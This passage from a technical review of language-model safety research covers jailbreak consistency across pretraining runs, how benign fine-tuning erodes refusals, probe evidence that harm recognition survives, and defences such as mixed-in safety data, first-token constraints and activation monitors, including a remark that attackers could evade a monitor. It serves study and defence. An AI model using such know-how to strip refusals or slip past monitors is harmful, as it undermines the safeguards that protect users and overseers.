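The researchers tested whether two models break on the same prompts by calculating the correlation r between their profiles. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly, so they divided r by √(ρₐρᵦ), where each ρ measures how consistent a model's profile is across repeated samples. For example, if two identical models each had a ρ of 0.95 and their measured profiles correlated at 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 1.

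| Measure | Same pretraining run | Different run, same recipe | Different run and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that reliably breaks one model reliably breaks the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A lead of 10–20 points for one jailbreak template over another reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which ones worked a good deal, and switching to different data added little further change. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Smaller models with 150 and 300 million parameters showed the same drop between the first two columns, as did a set of models trained on different safety data.

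Separate pretraining runs produce different profiles even with the same seed. The team repeated one pretraining run from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The rounding differences that can change a greedy answer also occur in training, and they build up over a long run. Models from the repeated runs correlated at 0.844 with each other and with the original, much closer to the 0.814 for separate seeds of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models that share a run. Profiles are specific enough to a run that 50 random prompts were enough to match a model to the correct one of the 75 runs 98% of the time.

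Pretraining data matters more for a separate question, how often jailbreaks work. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates to the pretraining data recipe, 32% to the particular base model within a recipe, and 19% to the seed of the safety training. The intervals around these shares are wide, and the one for the recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

WildGuard also made many mistakes on these prompts. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but after checking them the team estimated the true rate at 27.8%. The main finding still held when two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves. Models from one pretraining run again agreed more closely than models from different runs.

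More importantly, all 150 models were trained with both SFT and DPO, so the study can't show how much the choice between them matters. The correlations in the table are also between models trained on the same safety data, so they don't show how much changing that data would alter which jailbreaks work.

### What a comparison of two models can show

Suppose a researcher trains one model with SFT and another with DPO, and the DPO model gives in to 8% fewer jailbreak prompts, measured in percentage points. The 150 models suggest how much of that could be noise. A single model's average non-refusal rate had a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate for its recipe. A difference between two models contains both errors, so two models trained in exactly the same way would differ by as much as

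1.96 × √2 × 3.44 ≈ 9.5 points

in either direction before the gap became surprising at the usual 95% level. The 8-point advantage could easily come from the pretraining runs.

Starting both methods from the same base model removes part of this error. Within a recipe, the base model accounts for 32 of the remaining 51 percentage points of variance and the safety-training seed for 19. Without the base model's share, the standard error falls to about 3.44 × √(19/51), or 2.1 points, and the 95% range to about 6 points either way. This rough estimate assumes that larger models vary about as much as these small ones, which nobody has yet measured because it would take several full pretraining runs of a large model.

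By this standard, Tülu 3's drops of 19 and 25 points during DPO are too large to dismiss as seed noise. The same is true of the gap of at least 40 points between Llama2-7B-Chat and the SFT-only models with the same base. The change from 3.0% to 3.9% in Olmo 3 7B Instruct is too small to interpret, even though rates this low probably vary less.

A test with only one attack is less reliable. One part of the study used 91 jailbreak templates, and the most effective template on a given model remained the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of cases. Changing the template could therefore reverse the ranking of two models from different runs, even if neither is more robust overall. Searching for a new suffix on each model, as Meade and colleagues did, avoids relying on a single fixed prompt, but the result then depends partly on luck in the search.

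Even a large, repeatable gap between two models from one base would show only that something in their later training made the difference. To isolate the method, researchers would need models from several pretraining runs. They would train one copy of each with SFT on a set of safe answers and another with a preference method on the same answers paired with unsafe ones, then repeat both with new seeds. Chang and colleagues varied the pretraining runs and seeds but not the method. The two 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained with different methods, but they came from a single base model.

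## What further light tuning does to a preference-trained model

LIMA started from a base model, but many people who tune a model on a small dataset start from a finished chat model. A company might take Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests, and train it on a few thousand coding examples. This additional round of SFT may weaken any robustness the model gained from preference training. When the data are ordinary and nobody intends harm, researchers call this benign fine-tuning.

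### The first finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the effect of further light tuning on two RLHF-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each model for one pass over general instruction data. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the team calculated the share rated 5.

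After tuning on the Alpaca dataset, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Tuning on Dolly, another instruction dataset, did slightly less damage, while tuning on deliberately harmful examples did far more. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but extra passes over the data did not always do so.

The team suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless. Their tests could not distinguish between these, because the attack success rate (ASR) counts harmful answers the same way whether the model no longer recognises a request as harmful or recognises it and answers anyway.

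### Which data weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA, the lighter alternative to full fine-tuning, on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

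The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that five of the models answered under greedy decoding, averaged over the three seeds. Code-Alpaca consists of programming instructions.

| Model | Developer's training after pretraining | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT and DPO | 0.7% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% |
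| Gemma 3 12B | Learning from another model, reinforcement learning | 7.3% | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | SFT and reinforcement learning | 2.1% | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% |
| Ministral 8B | Not published | 24.3% | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% |

Tuning on general instructions weakened refusals the most. Tuning on medical exam questions mostly left them intact, and so did tuning on maths problems (GSM8K), except in OLMo 2. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did, raising Llama's rate to between 53.5% and 84.4%, depending on the dataset and seed. Changing only the seed could make a large difference. Three runs of Qwen3 14B on the same programming data ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%.

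Other studies give reasons not to treat maths data as safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA tuning on GSM8K, including for the same Llama 3.1 model. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 31% for the earlier Llama 3 8B Instruct after GSM8K tuning. They used more than four times as many examples as Cao and colleagues and adapted more parts of the network, and either change could explain the difference. They also found that a learning rate ten times higher reduced safety more but usually improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may choose the more harmful setting.

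The loss isn't inevitable, though. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic, using a low learning rate. The model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7% to 8% on HarmBench and fell from 1.6% to 1.3% on StrongREJECT.

Whether the answers are new to the model also seems to matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a small Llama model became much more harmful after tuning on other people's answers than after tuning on its own answers to the same questions. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so it can't explain most of the increase in harmfulness.

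### Recognition without refusal

To test whether tuning had erased the models' ability to recognize harmful requests, Cao and colleagues examined their internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original chat model. They then applied the same probe to every tuned version without retraining it. A retrained probe might have found the information in a new form, and they wanted to know whether the tuned models still encoded it in the original one.

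They read each model at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at this second position.

The measure of separation was

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores within the two groups. Dividing a tuned model's d′ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that survived tuning. The table gives medians, and counts refusals as weakened if tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 10 percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 models.

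| Place where the probe reads | Refusals weakened | Refusals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had shifted furthest. Models whose rate of harmful answers had risen more showed less separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point (rank correlation −0.87).

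The drift also came early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the first 200 training examples removed about half the separation before the answer. The rate of harmful answers had risen by 9 points by then, compared with 22 by the end of training.

Some drift just before the answer would happen anyway, since SFT trains the model on answers and each answer starts at that point. As a control, the team froze a probe that detected only whether a request was long. This probe also lost separation at that point, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely.

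The near-perfect result at the request may overstate recognition, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and the probe may partly have learnt to tell the collections apart. On requests from new sources, the probe was weaker even in the original models. Tuned models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the request and 46% before the answer. The loss was still much smaller at the request, but recognition was no longer fully intact.

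### Where the failure lies

These results count against forgetting as the main cause. The model still represents the request as harmful when the user's turn ends, but that information has less influence on how the answer begins. This fits the shallow safety alignment described earlier, in which refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. It also makes it less surprising that the damage happens so quickly, since a small change to the opening can undo a refusal without removing any knowledge.

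A probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects, so in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened directly. They aligned models with SFT or DPO, then tuned them on 100 benign examples, after which attacks succeeded up to 85.7% of the time. Inside the tuned models, the signal for refusal tokens still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher.

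They then copied internal states between a safe model and its tuned version, one layer at a time, and found that the final layers determined whether the model refused or complied. This experiment can't locate the fault precisely, because the state after the last layer determines the next token, so copying it is almost bound to change how the answer starts, wherever the fault arose. Cao and colleagues found that the models that had lost refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, which suggests that the problem starts well before the last layers.

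The more convincing evidence is that a fixed refusal-style opening cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights. The opening adds no knowledge about harm, so the model must already have had much of what it needed to refuse.

Guo and colleagues also found that models lost their refusals after further tuning, whether their safety training used SFT or DPO.

### How much of DPO's protection survives

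Of the methods Guan and colleagues compared, DPO on safety data gave the lowest ASR. They then tuned the same three models on a cleaned version of Alpaca. The table shows average ASRs for the original chat models, the DPO versions, and versions with flow steering, the best of the three steering methods.

| Version | Role-play, before | Role-play, after | Told not to refuse, before | Told not to refuse, after | Average rise |
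|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat models | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 21.5 points |
| With DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.1 points |
| With flow steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 22.7 points |

The DPO models had the largest average rise in ASR (27.1 percentage points) but still ended with the lowest ASR under both attacks because they started much lower. Averaged over the two attacks, their ASR rose from 2.2% to 29.3%, while the original chat models' ASR rose from 35.0% to 56.5%.

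However, the low starting point doesn't fully explain the larger rise. Before tuning, the DPO models' odds of producing a harmful answer under the role-play attack were about 25 times lower than the original models' odds. After tuning, they were less than 4 times lower. The figures for the other attack are nearly the same. DPO's advantage on the role-play attack shrank only from 38 to 30 percentage points. So tuning removed much of DPO's protection in relative terms, but a user who tried these attacks would still get far fewer harmful answers from the DPO models.

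Light tuning removed a larger share of DPO's side effect, extra refusals of harmless prompts, than of its benefit. Before tuning, the DPO models refused about 7 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the original models did. After tuning, the gap was less than 1 point (17.5% against 16.9%).

The study has no SFT version for comparison, so it can't show whether DPO's protection lasts longer than SFT's. The exact size of DPO's rise is also uncertain, because some of the experiments used only one training seed and Cao and colleagues' results varied so much between seeds.

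### More variation between samples

Many of these tests used greedy decoding, which can hide part of the damage. If benign tuning cut the refusing token's lead in the earlier two-token example from 3 logits to 1, greedy decoding would still pick the refusing token every time, but the chance of sampling the complying token at temperature 1 would rise from 4.7% to 27%.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how much results vary after such tuning. The study tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then put 440 unsafe requests to each model five times at temperature 0.7. The scores generally varied more after tuning than before. Across five training seeds with the same data and settings, the widest range was from 73% to 82% of requests answered.

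The answers also varied in severity. When Mistral tuned on Dolly complied with requests for hate speech, its answers were only mildly toxic on average, but some were highly toxic. The Llama models' answers were always more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral's showed no clear difference.

LIMA's remark about unlucky samples lacked this kind of evidence. However, the paper reporting it links to the base versions of both starting models, though it describes them as instruction-tuned. If the links are right, the results describe SFT-only models. They are also scores for a whole test, so they don't give the probability of a harmful response to any single prompt.

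In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead became less harmful after tuning through the company's own service, possibly because OpenAI adds safety measures during or after tuning.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest protection is to add refusals to the tuning data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into Alpaca before tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 examples reduced the share of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Both rates were far above the 5.5% measured before tuning.

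Zhang and colleagues found that whether mixing in safety examples helps can depend on which examples are used. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from either Aegis or BeaverTails, two public collections. The table shows the ASR averaged over seven tuning tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Selected BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
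|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 12.3% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, probably because some of its "safety" answers were poor. The selection method favours requests where the reference answer is internally much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer is, so in effect it picks the requests that the model currently gets wrong.

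Part of the gain comes simply from considering only examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Another method kept only refusals and balanced the types of harm, without checking the model's own answers, and it still lowered Llama's BeaverTails figure to 27.9%. Choosing the longest safety answers made things worse, even with Aegis, where Llama's ASR rose to 53.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that long answers dilute the refusal signal, which sits mostly in the first few tokens.

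Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2%. The main cost was over-refusal, which tended to rise as the ASR fell.

### Protecting the first tokens

If refusals depend on how an answer starts, a developer could let tuning change everything except the opening. In their work on shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues did this by multiplying the training signal for each token by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · [log π_chat(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)]),

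where π_chat is the chat model before tuning, π is the model during tuning, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. At the start, the two models agree and the weight is 1, as in ordinary SFT. Once tuning has doubled a token's probability, the weight falls to 0.4 if β is 2, but only to 0.97 if β is 0.1. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening soon resists further change while later tokens learn almost freely.

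For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 1.5% before tuning, the results were:

| Tuning data | ASR, ordinary SFT | ASR, constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On summaries and queries, the constraint prevented most of the safety loss with little reduction in task performance. On GSM8K, ordinary SFT caused hardly any safety loss, yet the constraint lowered accuracy by more than 4 points. Google's Gemma 1.1 7B barely lost safety under ordinary SFT on these tasks, so the constraint made little difference to its ASR.

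Wang and colleagues instead keep the probabilities of 50 tokens common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", steady throughout the answer. On the harmless news-sorting data, this lowered the HarmBench figure from 8% to 6% but also reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. A developer who tunes on data like this loses some accuracy for very little extra safety, and can discover this only by testing the model without the constraint.

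### Repair after tuning

If the ability to recognise harm survives, a little retraining should restore refusals. Guo and colleagues restored them with a few safety examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report full recovery from a single example, with no loss of usefulness, even in models tuned on harmful data. But *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which compares several ways of retraining models that had lost their safety, finds that DPO usually restored the most safety but made the models less useful. The probe results make recovery with little retraining plausible, but a model that again refuses plain requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, as the SFT-only models with good refusals were.

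A developer can also add a monitor without changing the tuned model. Guan and colleagues used a probe to check finished answers and replace the flagged ones with refusals. For their DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B, benign tuning had raised the average ASR from 5.8% to 50.0%, and the monitor lowered it to 4.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to evade it too.

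*HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small classifier for each tuned model from changes in its internal activity and refuses prompts that the classifier flags. Harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while task accuracy stayed within 1% on average.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor's threshold needs to be set carefully. With the threshold set on familiar data, their probe flagged only 27–51% of harmful requests from new sources when applied at the end of the request, even in the original chat models. When applied just before the answer, it flagged 97–99% of them, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Benign tuning also weakens the signal at this second position.
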